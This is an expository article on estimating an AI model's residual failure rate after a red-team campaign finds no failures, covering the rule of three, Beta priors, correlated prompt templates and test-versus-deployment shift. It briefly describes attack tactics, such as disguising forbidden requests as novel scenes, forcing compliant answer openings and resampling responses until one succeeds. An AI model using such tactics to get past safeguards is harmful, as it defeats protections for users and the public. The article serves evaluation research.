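# Estimating the Failure Rate That Remains After Red-Teaming: Priors and Correlated Test Cases

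## What a clean red-team result leaves unknown

Red-teaming tests an AI model by attacking it. People or programs search for inputs that lead the model to do what its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a weapon or revealing private data. For a language model, which writes text in reply to text, the input is a prompt, and many attacks disguise a forbidden request as an innocent one. Developers have traditionally used red-teaming to find weaknesses, but increasingly they also report its results as numbers, the most reassuring being zero failures. Bengio, Clare and colleagues caution in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a risk may be high even when a red team has not found it. Red teams often miss flaws, especially when they have little access to the model or few resources. Results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds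 of attack they run and which tools the model can use.

Zero failures in a set of red-team attempts is compatible with many failure rates. How high the rate could still be depends on the number of attempts, but also on what one had reason to believe about the rate beforehand and whether the attempts were independent.

Suppose a red team sends a model 1,000 prompts, 25 written from each of 40 templates. One template might wrap each request in a scene from a novel, and another might present it as a question from a safety inspector. The 25 prompts from one template form a family. The model responds once to each prompt, and a judge, which may be a person or another program, checks every response against a written rule. A response is a failure if the judge decides that it breaks the rule. The judge finds no failures in the 1,000 responses, so the team has a clean result.

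### The failure rate and what it belongs to

The quantity of interest is the residual failure rate: the unknown probability that a use of the tested model, drawn from a stated distribution of uses, ends in a failure. Write P(x) for the share of uses that consist of input x, and f(x) for the probability that the model's response to x is a failure. The residual failure rate is then

p = Σ P(x) · f(x),

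with the sum running over all possible inputs. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives this formula for software that always answers the same input in the same way, so that f(x) is either 0 or 1. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, and f(x) can lie anywhere in between.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the observed failure rate depends on the method of attack, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the way of sampling, as well as on the model. A tester who changes any of those four conditions gets a different rate from the same model, so Kaur rejects treating "the model's failure rate" as a property of the model alone.

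An attacker's success rate can depend heavily on how many responses they sample. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, consider a prompt that succeeds in 1% of single responses. An attacker who samples 392 responses and keeps the best will succeed with it about 98% of the time. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, undisguised, to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. When they sampled 50 responses per prompt at a setting that makes the output very random, at least one response was judged a success for 83% of the prompts. The earlier study had reported 31% for single responses, though with a different judge. The clean result in the example above rests on one response per prompt, so it bounds the failure rate for a user who asks once, but not for one who regenerates the response fifty times.

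The measured failure rate also depends on the judge's errors. Suppose a fraction α of responses break the rule, and the judge correctly flags a share TPR of these (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a share FPR of the rest (the false positive rate). The expected measured rate is then TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α). In an illustration by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two systems. For clean results, the main concern is missed violations. If a judge raises no false alarms but catches only 70% of violations, a true rate of 0.3% gives an expected measured rate of 0.21%.

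Finally, the failure rate depends on the distribution of uses. Zhao points out that two people can run the same program, and one may constantly hit the inputs that trigger a fault while the other almost never does.

### The chance of a clean result

Call the unit that counts as one test a trial. In the example a trial is one prompt with its one response. If the probability of failure in a trial is p, the trial passes with probability 1 − p. If the trials are also independent, so that their probabilities multiply, all n of them pass with probability

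(1 − p)^n.

This is the false certification probability: the chance that a model with failure rate p produces a clean result anyway. For 1,000 independent trials it takes these values:

| True failure rate p | Chance of no failure in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 0.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.1% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 90.5% |

A model that fails once in a hundred uses will almost never pass such a campaign. One that fails once in a thousand will pass more than a third of the time, and one that fails once in ten thousand will usually pass. Even that lowest rate matters at scale, because a model used a million times a day would fail about a hundred times daily.

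An upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance, so we set (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged it on surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero mortality for their new keyhole operations. They examined published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries still ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series.

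For 1,000 prompts the rule gives 0.3% (the exact figure is 0.299%). The bound is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.003% takes 100,000 clean independent trials.

### A confidence bound is not a belief

The 95% in "95% upper bound of 0.3%" describes the procedure used to compute the bound. Whatever the true failure rate is, a tester who always computes the bound this way will, over many campaigns, put it below the true rate at most 5% of the time. For a clean result, this means that a model with a failure rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. Most readers will misread the bound as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

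If all of a developer's models fail in 0.5% of uses, about one campaign in 150 will come out clean by luck. After each clean campaign, the tester will report an upper bound of 0.3%, which will be wrong every time. The procedure still achieves its stated confidence level, since the other 149 campaigns turn up failures and lead to higher bounds. But someone with a clean result wants to know that particular model's failure rate, and to estimate it they need some idea of which rates were plausible before testing.

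Bayesian statistics incorporates that idea. The prior is the probability distribution over the failure rate before the test. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result at each possible failure rate p, which for a clean result is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution after the test.

Take only two possible rates, 0.2% and 0.01%, and suppose a tester thinks them equally likely. With 1,000 clean independent trials the likelihoods are 0.135 and 0.905. The posterior probability of the higher rate is

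(0.5 × 0.135) / (0.5 × 0.135 + 0.5 × 0.905) ≈ 0.13.

The clean result lowers the probability of the higher failure rate from 50% to 13%, and the expected failure rate from 0.105% to about 0.035%. A more suspicious tester, who gave the higher rate a 90% chance beforehand, still gives it a 57% chance after seeing the same data, with an expected rate of about 0.12%. The rule-of-three bound is the same for both testers, and it doesn't help them choose between the two candidate rates because both lie below it.

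The difference can be large. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, revisit a medical example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent, a substance radiologists give patients before imaging, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler and colleagues instead start from a prior whose mean is the old agent's risk and which puts a 95% probability on rates below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the posterior puts a 95% probability on rates below 0.11%. Both calculations are correct, but the second bound is about a sixteenth of the first because it relies on a belief about similar agents. Someone who does not share that belief has no reason to accept the figure. Such beliefs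 are harder to form about AI models, because a new version may behave quite unlike the last.

### When trials are not independent

The calculations so far multiply the probabilities of separate trials, which assumes that the trials are independent. Two trials are independent if, for any given failure rate, knowing the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of the other. Outcomes can still change what a tester believes about the rate itself. According to Zhao, a tester can treat pass-or-fail outcomes as independent only if each input is a separate draw from the same distribution, the system keeps the same configuration and starts afresh each time, and the judge is accurate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, accept the assumption for language models when every task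 runs in a new session without memory of earlier ones. They reject it for long conversations and for agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

Prompts that share a template can have correlated results even when each is run in a new session. Suppose the developer has trained the model to refuse anything that resembles a scene from a novel. All 25 prompts in that family will then pass for the same reason, and the red team will learn little or nothing more from the 25 passes than from one. Even a tendency for prompts in a family to pass or fail together is enough to cause this problem. Kaur notes that, at a given average failure rate, positive correlation within families makes a clean result more likely, so the clean result is weaker evidence than (1 − p)^n implies.

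When the same program judges the responses for every family of test cases, one error can affect all the families. If the program labels every answer in verse harmless, every harmful poem passes, whichever template produced it. Running more prompts will not expose the mistake if the same judge scores the responses.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one trial when attackers learn as they go. An expert may send a hundred prompts, basing each on the reply to the previous one. Kaur counts this as a single trial, with a second beginning only when a different operator, or the same program with a new random seed, starts from scratch. A team that reports such a campaign as a hundred tests has overstated the sample size, n, by a factor of 100.

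### Test distribution and deployment distribution

Even independent trials bound the failure rate only under the distribution they were drawn from. Let Q be the distribution of the red team's prompts and P the distribution of real use. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request in English but complies with every one in Welsh, and the red team writes only in English. The red team will find no failures, however many prompts it tries. If a tenth of real uses are harmful requests in Welsh, though, the failure rate in deployment is 10%. Kaur makes the general point that the failures may all lie in a region where prompts from Q almost never fall and prompts from P nearly always do, so a clean result under Q puts no upper limit on the failure rate under P.

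Inferring the deployment failure rate from the test failure rate requires an assumption about how the two distributions are related. A simple one is a cap on how far they differ. If no input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test distribution, the deployment failure rate is at most ten times the test failure rate, and a bound of 0.3% becomes a bound of 3%. This also assumes that the model behaves in deployment as it did under test. If the tester knows both distributions, reweighting gives a better estimate. The tester can over-sample the dangerous inputs and then, as Zhao describes, weight each outcome by how often its input occurs in real use. Neither method works in the Welsh example, because the test never includes the relevant inputs and so produces no outcomes to weight.

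It is often plausible that a model fails less in ordinary use than under red-teaming, because red-team prompts are far nastier than ordinary traffic. But this is also a linking assumption, and it can fail where ordinary users send kinds of prompts that attackers did not think of. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale of textual similarity, the attack prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. The attack prompts therefore do not represent ordinary use, though they may still be close to what real attackers send.

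Software engineers call the distribution that matters the operational profile. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, define it as the specification of a program's inputs and their relative frequencies in use, and tell testers to choose test cases in the same proportions. They also let testers leave out repetitive cases to find failures faster. In their worked project this doubles the failure rate in testing, so they use a factor of two as the linking assumption and halve the measured rate to predict the rate in the field.

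Red teams mostly do not sample in proportion to use, and for good reason. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults to remove from testing that supports a decision to accept a system, and cites a study of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults were of a kind that each caused a failure, on average, once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Readers can therefore infer little about the failure rate from a long list of weaknesses without knowing how often users encounter each one.

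A language model has too many possible inputs to list, so the profile has to group them by kind of use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides all possible requests into groups of similar difficulty and estimates each group's share from a log of actual use. The overall failure rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by these shares. Suppose a model fails in 2% of deliberate attacks and in 0.01% of everything else. If attacks make up 1% of use, the overall rate is about 0.03%. If they make up 20%, the same model's overall rate is about 0.41%. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine random tests, a prior and the distribution of inputs, so a tester can revise the estimate when assumptions about that distribution change. The share of deliberate attacks is hard to estimate. Kaur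 knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and a developer can count only the attacks in its own logs that somebody recognised.

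## How the prior over failure rates sets the estimate

A prior with only two possible failure rates, like the 0.2% and 0.01% used earlier, makes Bayesian updating easy to follow, but a usable prior has to cover every rate from 0 to 1. Testers usually choose a Beta distribution because they can update it by adding the pass and fail counts to its parameters. We assume for now that the trials are independent and come from the distribution of uses we care about.

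### Updating a Beta prior

A Beta distribution has two positive parameters, a and b. Its density at a failure rate p is proportional to

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1),

and its mean is a/(a + b). If k of n independent trials fail, the likelihood is proportional to p^k · (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two expressions and collecting the exponents gives

p^(a+k−1) · (1 − p)^(b+n−k−1),

which is the formula for another Beta distribution. A Beta(a, b) prior therefore becomes a Beta(a + k, b + n − k) posterior: the tester adds the failures to a and the passes to b. The posterior mean is (a + k)/(a + b + n). The 95% upper bound is the rate below which 95% of the posterior probability lies.

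Winkler and colleagues interpret a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior as imaginary data: *a* failures in *a* + *b* earlier trials. This shows why the estimate is so sensitive to the prior when testing finds no failures. The numerator of the posterior mean is then *a* itself, so halving *a* halves the estimate. With ten observed failures, changing *a* from 1 to 1/2 only lowers the numerator from 11 to 10.5.

The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all failure rates as equally likely. After the 1,000 clean trials in the running example, the posterior is Beta(1, 1001), with a mean of 1/1,002, or 0.10%. The posterior probability that the failure rate exceeds x is (1 − x)^1001. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of 0.30%. The classical bound comes from the same equation with an exponent of 1,000, so the two bounds are almost identical.

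In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) prove that the number of trials required by the classical method and by the Bayesian method with a uniform prior always differs by exactly one. Their example is a program that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. To be 99% confident that it fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, the classical method requires 4,603 test demands without a failure and the Bayesian method requires 4,602.

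The other common choice is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), whose density is lowest in the middle and rises steeply towards 0 and 1. The posterior is then Beta(0.5, 1000.5), with a mean of 0.05% and an upper bound of 0.19%.

### Where the standard priors come from

The uniform prior is the oldest default. *Bayes, Reproducibility and the Quest for Truth* (Fraser, Bédard and colleagues) traces the use of default priors from Bayes in 1763 through Laplace in 1812 to Harold Jeffreys in the twentieth century. The usual argument for a uniform prior is that someone who knows nothing about a rate has no reason to favour one value over another. Laplace's rule of succession follows from this prior. After n passes in n trials, the probability that the next trial passes is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 1,001/1,002 for the running example.

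Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this formula to software development methods. If a method's first five projects all produced adequate programs, the formula gives only a 6/7 chance that the sixth will too. They think even this is probably optimistic, since the new project may not resemble the old ones.

A prior that is flat on one scale can be far from flat on another, which is a problem for the argument from ignorance. On a scale of powers of ten, the uniform prior is far from flat, with 90% of its probability on failure rates above 10% and only 0.1% on rates below one in 1,000. Jeffreys looked for a rule that would give the same prior whichever scale the tester used. According to *Theory of Probability revisited* (2008), Jeffreys's book *Theory of Probability* states the general principle for deriving such priors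 from Fisher information.

Fisher information measures how well data can distinguish between neighbouring values of a parameter. For one pass-or-fail trial with failure rate p, it is 1/(p(1 − p)). Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of this, p^(−1/2) · (1 − p)^(−1/2), which is the shape of Beta(1/2, 1/2). The rule gives equivalent priors whether a tester works with p or with another scale φ, such as the logarithm of p. Changing the scale multiplies the Fisher information by (dp/dφ)², so its square root is multiplied by |dp/dφ|, the same factor that applies to a probability density. The Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior puts about 2% of its probability on failure rates below one in 1,000, twenty times as much as the uniform prior does.

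A third candidate, Beta(0, 0), adds no imaginary data, but it is unusable after a clean result. Its density is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), and the area under that curve is infinite, so it is not a real probability distribution. If the tests produce at least one pass and one failure, the posterior is still a proper Beta distribution, with mean k/n. After a clean result, however, the posterior density is proportional to (1 − p)^(n−1)/p. The area under this curve is infinite near zero, so no rescaling can make it equal 1. Using a very small positive a instead doesn't help, because a tester can make the upper bound as low as they like by shrinking a. Beta(0.1, 0.1) already gives an upper bound of 0.06% in the running example.

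### What statisticians recommend when nothing has failed

Winkler and colleagues conclude that "non-informative" priors are unsuitable for zero-event data. In their example of 167 patients without a serious reaction, Beta(a, a) priors with a between 0 and 1 give upper bounds from almost zero to 1.8%. With ten patients, the range extends to 24%. Because these priors are symmetric, they also put half of the probability on failure rates above 50%, which is absurd both for an established type of medicine and for a model trained to refuse.

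They prefer that the tester state a real belief, for example by choosing a mean and a 95th percentile and fitting a Beta distribution to them. If many comparable failure rates have been measured, the tester can fit the distribution to those instead. A red team might expect a failure rate of about 0.1% from experience with similar models and be 95% sure that it is below 0.4%. Beta(0.5, 499.5) fits both beliefs. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the updated distribution has a mean of 0.03% and a 95% upper bound of 0.13%.

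Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, recommend the uniform prior as a default. They find that, of the common non-informative priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with the rule of three. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, also favours the uniform prior for trials with more than two possible outcomes, where a rival all-purpose prior is inadequate if some outcomes never occur. A red team that sorts failures into many kinds will often have categories with no failures. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable classical treatment of detectors that register no events, and compared several uniform and reference priors as Bayesian alternatives.

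Another option is to start from the decision. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) reduces the choice of prior to asking an expert which "borderline" priors, those at which the preferred decision would change, are plausible. An expert who can't specify a full prior distribution may still be able to judge that the prior needed to justify release is implausible.

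The uniform prior works well as a convention for reporting an upper bound, because it gives the familiar rule-of-three figure and can't be tuned. But it poorly describes what anyone believes about a trained model, and a cautious bound can mislead when used in another calculation. Winkler and colleagues faced this problem when the newborn daughter of one of them became the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder depended on the test's false-alarm rate. Using the rule-of-three bound for that rate gave a chance of less than 2%, while using the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice gave 5.3%, so the cautious bound made the disorder look less likely. A red team can make the same mistake when a judge with no known false alarms flags its first response, because assuming a high false-alarm rate makes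 the flag easier to dismiss.

Miller and colleagues recommend their formulas, which also need a prior, particularly for reusable software and software on which lives depend. A tester could build a prior for reusable software from its history. A later study of their method, *Quantifying parameters for Bayesian prior assumptions when estimating the probability of failure*, examines how to obtain such outside information and combine it with random test results. It treats this as a separate problem from correcting for a test distribution that differs from actual use. Test results can't supply the prior's parameters, and a precise formula doesn't help if the tester has guessed them.

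### Predicting failure-free use

A developer may be less interested in the failure rate than in whether the model will get through its next m uses without a failure. For a known rate p the chance is (1 − p)^m. Since p is unknown, the tester averages this over the posterior. After a clean result the posterior is Beta(a, b + n), and multiplying its density by (1 − p)^m merely adds m to the second parameter. The average is therefore

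B(a, b + n + m) / B(a, b + n) ≈ ((b + n)/(b + n + m))^a,

where B(a, b) is the area under the curve p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1). When b is small compared with n, this is roughly (n/(n + m))^a. Under the uniform prior the exact chance is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and setting m = 1 gives back the rule of succession.

The following table applies these formulas to the 1,000 clean trials.

| Prior | Mean failure rate | 95% upper bound | Chance of no failure in 1,000 more uses | Chance of no failure in 1,000,000 more uses |
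|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 0.10% | 0.30% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.05% | 0.19% | 71% | 3.2% |
| Beta(0.5, 499.5) | 0.03% | 0.13% | 77% | 3.9% |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.01% | 0.06% | 93% | 50% |

The upper bounds under the uniform and Jeffreys priors differ by a factor of 1.6, but the chances of a million clean uses differ by a factor of 32. The upper bounds are closer because they depend mostly on the failure rate at which the clean result becomes implausible, around 0.3%. At a rate of 1%, the clean result would be almost impossible, so the posterior puts almost no probability on rates that high under any of these priors.

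The clean result does little to distinguish between very low failure rates. Its probability is 99% if the rate is 0.001% and 99.9% if the rate is 0.0001%. Yet over a million uses, the first rate implies about ten failures and a 0.005% chance of none, while the second implies about one failure and a 37% chance of none. The weight each rate gets depends almost entirely on the prior, specifically on a, which controls how much probability lies close to zero. The parameter b works like extra clean trials. Adding 499 of them to the Jeffreys prior lowers the upper bound by a third but raises the chance of a million clean uses only from 3.2% to 3.9%.

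However, the upper bound is stable only across priors with similar values of a. The informative prior that Winkler and colleagues used for the contrast agent was equivalent to just 28 imaginary patients, but it lowered the bound sharply because its value of a was only 0.042.

For programs that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini derive a formula of the same form, with hours in place of trials. Under a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, a program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. In another of their examples, a tester who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours can test for only a thousand, and so must more or less believe in the million hours before testing begins.

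Littlewood and Wright argue that safety requirements should nevertheless take the form of predictions. A 99% bound of one in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that the failure rate lies anywhere between one in 1,000 and certain failure, and the operator cannot tell from it how often the system will fail. In their reactor example, a uniform prior and 4,602 clean demands give a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, but only an 82% chance of surviving the next 1,000. Their point is sound, but it is hard to apply to a widely used AI model, because deployment may involve thousands of times as many uses as testing did, and a prediction over that many uses depends mainly on the prior.

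Tuyl and colleagues warn against the related shortcut of treating three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of failures in a future set of trials. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at most three failures in the next 1,000 uses is about 94%, so the error is small in that case, but the limit would be useless for a longer period.

### Could the failure rate be exactly zero?

A Beta prior gives no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. If a tester thinks that a model might never fail, the prior needs a separate lump of probability at that point. Call its size w, and write L(n) for the average chance that a model with some positive failure rate passes n trials. After n clean trials, the chance of m more is

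(w + (1 − w) · L(n + m)) / (w + (1 − w) · L(n)).

Suppose the prior gives a zero failure rate probability w of one half and spreads the other half uniformly over all possible rates. A model that can fail then has an average chance of 1/1,001 of passing 1,000 trials, so after 1,000 clean trials the posterior probability of a zero failure rate is 99.9%. The chance of a million further clean uses is also 99.9%, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is zero. Even with w at 1%, the chance of a million clean uses is 91%, compared with 0.1% when w is zero.

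Much of this optimism comes from the uniform part of the prior, which gives faulty programs an average failure rate of 50%. A program that bad would fail within a few tests, so a short clean run is enough to make the tester confident that the program under test has no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, therefore call the uniform part's apparent caution "deceptive". If the non-zero half of the prior has the Jeffreys shape instead, the chance of a million clean uses is 98%. Under the least favourable choice for that half, it falls to about 50%, which is the prior probability that the failure rate is zero.

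Software engineers have a serious case for giving some prior probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. An ordinary program fails only if it contains a fault, and some programs are simple enough for their designers to get everything right. In *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) call a program perfect if it will never fail, however long it runs. They point out that perfection may be easier to believe than a tiny failure rate. An engineer can support a claim of perfection with a simple design and mathematical proofs, whereas claiming a failure rate of one in a billion seems to admit that the program has faults while also claiming to know that they almost never cause failures.

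The claim that a program is perfect also holds for any period of use. To be 99% sure that a system will survive 100 demands, the operator needs a failure rate of about one in 10,000, and for 10,000 demands, about one in a million. Being 99% sure that the program is perfect is enough for any number of demands. According to Strigini and Povyakalo, the claim can even hold in new environments, provided that the possible demands and the correct responses to them stay the same. They still want test evidence for the case in which the program has faults. A 90% chance that the program is perfect would not be very reassuring if a faulty version would fail catastrophically on one flight in a hundred.

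Littlewood and Strigini are more sceptical about the supporting evidence. A proof may contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. In 1993 they thought that proofs might eventually give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. Strigini and Povyakalo acknowledge that a track record can't establish that earlier products were fault-free, only that they ran for a long time without trouble. They therefore suggest placing the lump at a very small positive rate when the evidence supports no more than that.

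The way a language model produces text is an additional obstacle to a failure rate of zero. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain the mechanism in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score l for every token in its vocabulary, and the probability of a token is proportional to exp(l/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. This probability is greater than zero for any positive temperature and finite scores. If the system samples directly from these probabilities, every possible text up to the maximum length can appear in response to every prompt, including texts that break the rule, so the failure rate is above zero, though it may be tiny.

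But many systems restrict which tokens can be chosen. With top-k sampling, the system considers only the k most probable tokens. With top-p sampling, it considers only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so a given prompt always produces the same response. All three methods can make a failing text impossible for a particular prompt. The residual failure rate would be zero only if every failing text were impossible for every prompt that occurs in use.

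A low enough failure rate is also no different in practice from zero. With a failure rate of one in a trillion, a model would almost certainly get through a million uses without failing. The objection from sampling therefore rules out a lump at exactly zero in some systems, but not a lump very close to zero. The better objection to a lump near zero is the lack of evidence for it. Nobody has proved that a large language model always obeys a rule such as "do not help anyone build a weapon", and the model's design is too complex to check by reading it.

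Zhao and colleagues interpret the probability of perfection as the share of perfect programs among those a development process might produce. To estimate the equivalent share for AI models, a developer would need several earlier, similarly trained models with long records of use and no failures under the same rule. In the Llama 2 results described earlier, repeated sampling broke through on 83% of the prompts, which is evidence against a high share. A prior that puts a lot of probability on a failure rate at or near zero is therefore hard to defend for a language model on its own.

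Assigning some probability to having no faults may be defensible for a simple program around the model. If the rule forbids printing sixteen-digit numbers, a short filter that deletes them could be free of faults. The model and filter together then resemble the protection systems that Zhao and colleagues study, in which either of two channels can prevent an accident. Suppose the first channel has a known probability of failing, and the second has a known probability of being imperfect. If these two events are independent, the probability that the whole system fails is at most the product of the two probabilities. For example, if the model produces a sixteen-digit number in one response in 1,000 and the filter has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the probability that a response gets through with such a number is at most 1 in 100,000.

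The bound deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect second channel fails whenever the first one does. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, shows that this assumption can make the tester too optimistic once test results come in. Suppose the red team gets the model (the first channel) to produce a forbidden number and the filter (the second) deletes it. Under the assumption, an imperfect filter would have failed, so the tester must conclude with certainty that the filter is perfect. One success can't justify that conclusion, so a tester who uses the bound should not update on such events without revising the assumption.

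### One prior for each prompt

Longjohn and colleagues apply Beta updating to language models, but they estimate a separate failure rate for each prompt in a fixed set, each with its own Beta prior and posterior. They sample several responses to each prompt, and a judge marks whether each response has some property, such as being a refusal. The evaluator can then combine the posteriors to answer questions about the whole set, such as how many prompts the model refuses more than 95% of the time.

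In their main safety experiment, they sent 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024. Each prompt also told the model to begin its answer as though it were complying. They sampled up to 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. They chose the Jeffreys prior because they expected the model to refuse each request either nearly always or nearly never.

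With greedy decoding, the model refused 98 of the 100 requests. Under sampling, the most probable number of requests with a refusal rate above 95% was 94. Four of the requests refused under greedy decoding therefore probably had a failure rate of at least 5%. Greedy decoding alone would not have shown how often the model fails to refuse those 98 requests under sampling. There was also at least one request that the model almost never refused.

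The prior matters a lot when there are few responses per prompt. If a model refuses a request ten times out of ten, the Jeffreys prior gives a 69% probability that its true refusal rate exceeds 95%, and the uniform prior gives 43%. After 50 refusals out of 50, these probabilities are 98% and 93%.

Longjohn and colleagues also used uniform priors in a second experiment, which compared GPT-4o mini with another small model, GPT-4.1 nano, on 80 ordinary prompts. With greedy decoding, a third model acting as judge preferred GPT-4o mini's answer on 41 prompts. Repeated sampling gave GPT-4o mini a similar average chance of winning, with a 95% interval of 51% to 53%, but indicated that it would win at least three times out of four on only about 23 prompts. They needed fewer samples when they always chose the prompt whose next response was expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. The same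 strategy gave no significant advantage in the refusal experiment, because the model refused most requests nearly every time.

Using a separate prior for each prompt gives an implausible estimate in the running example, where each of the 1,000 prompts has only one response and none of the responses failed. A single pass turns the Jeffreys prior for a prompt into Beta(0.5, 1.5), which has a mean of 25%, so the estimated average failure rate over all the prompts is also 25%. Worse, the 95% interval is narrow, roughly 23% to 27%, because the errors of 1,000 estimates treated as independent average out. Applying the same Jeffreys prior once, to a failure rate shared by all prompts, gives an estimate of 0.05%.

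The 500-fold difference comes from what the tester assumes about how prompts are related. If each prompt has its own independent prior, 999 passes don't change the estimate for the thousandth prompt, whereas if all prompts share a single failure rate, each pass counts fully as evidence about every other prompt. Neither assumption is realistic for prompts written from 40 templates. Longjohn and colleagues acknowledge that their model treats prompts as independent and that a refusal of one request may change what an evaluator should expect for similar ones. They suggest hierarchical models, in which the result on one prompt affects the estimates for related prompts without requiring them all to have exactly the same failure rate.

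## Priors known only in part, and the most a clean result can show

A tester who can't justify a whole prior distribution may still be able to name two failure rates that matter: p_high, which would be too high to accept, and p_low, which would be low enough. The prior odds are the probability of the higher rate divided by the probability of the lower one. After n independent trials without a failure,

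posterior odds = prior odds × [(1 − p_high)/(1 − p_low)]^n.

The last factor is the likelihood ratio. For the rates of 0.2% and 0.01% used earlier, 1,000 clean trials give a ratio of about 0.15. The two testers in that example started from different odds and still disagree about the model, but they can agree that the clean result divided the odds by almost seven.

### How many clean trials a given shift takes

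Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to calculate what a clean result can establish. Kaur sets the lower rate at a fraction r of the higher rate p, usually one half, because a halving is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. To multiply the odds of the higher rate by τ or less, a clean result needs

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

independent trials. The table gives the number for r = 1/2.

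| Reduction in the odds of the higher rate | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| By a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| By a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If the 1,000 prompts in the running example were independent, their clean result would divide the odds of a 1% failure rate against a 0.5% rate by about 150. It would divide the odds of 0.1% against 0.05% by only 1.6, and the odds of 0.01% against 0.005% by 1.05, so it would barely help distinguish the two lowest rates.

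How large a shift to demand depends on the costs of error. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one, and let O be the prior odds that the model is unsafe. Release has the lower expected cost if the posterior odds are at most 1/L, so the likelihood ratio must be at most

τ = 1/(L · O).

In Kaur's example, a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay, and who starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01. This requires 915 clean prompts at a 1% failure rate, or 92,097 at 0.01%. If the regulator instead starts from odds of 9 to 1 against the model, the 1% rate requires 1,351 prompts. The number of prompts grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate, but only with the logarithm of the prior odds and of how much worse an unsafe release is than a delay. People who disagree sharply about how bad an unsafe release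 would be may therefore still agree on roughly how much testing is enough, provided they agree on which failure rate would be unacceptable.

### The limit set by the testing budget

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the most that one result can shift belief within a fixed budget. For a red team that can afford N independent trials, the most reassuring result is N passes. Rescoring or summarising the results can't raise the ceiling, because it adds no information about the model. Solving the sample-size formula for the failure rate gives the boundary

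p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

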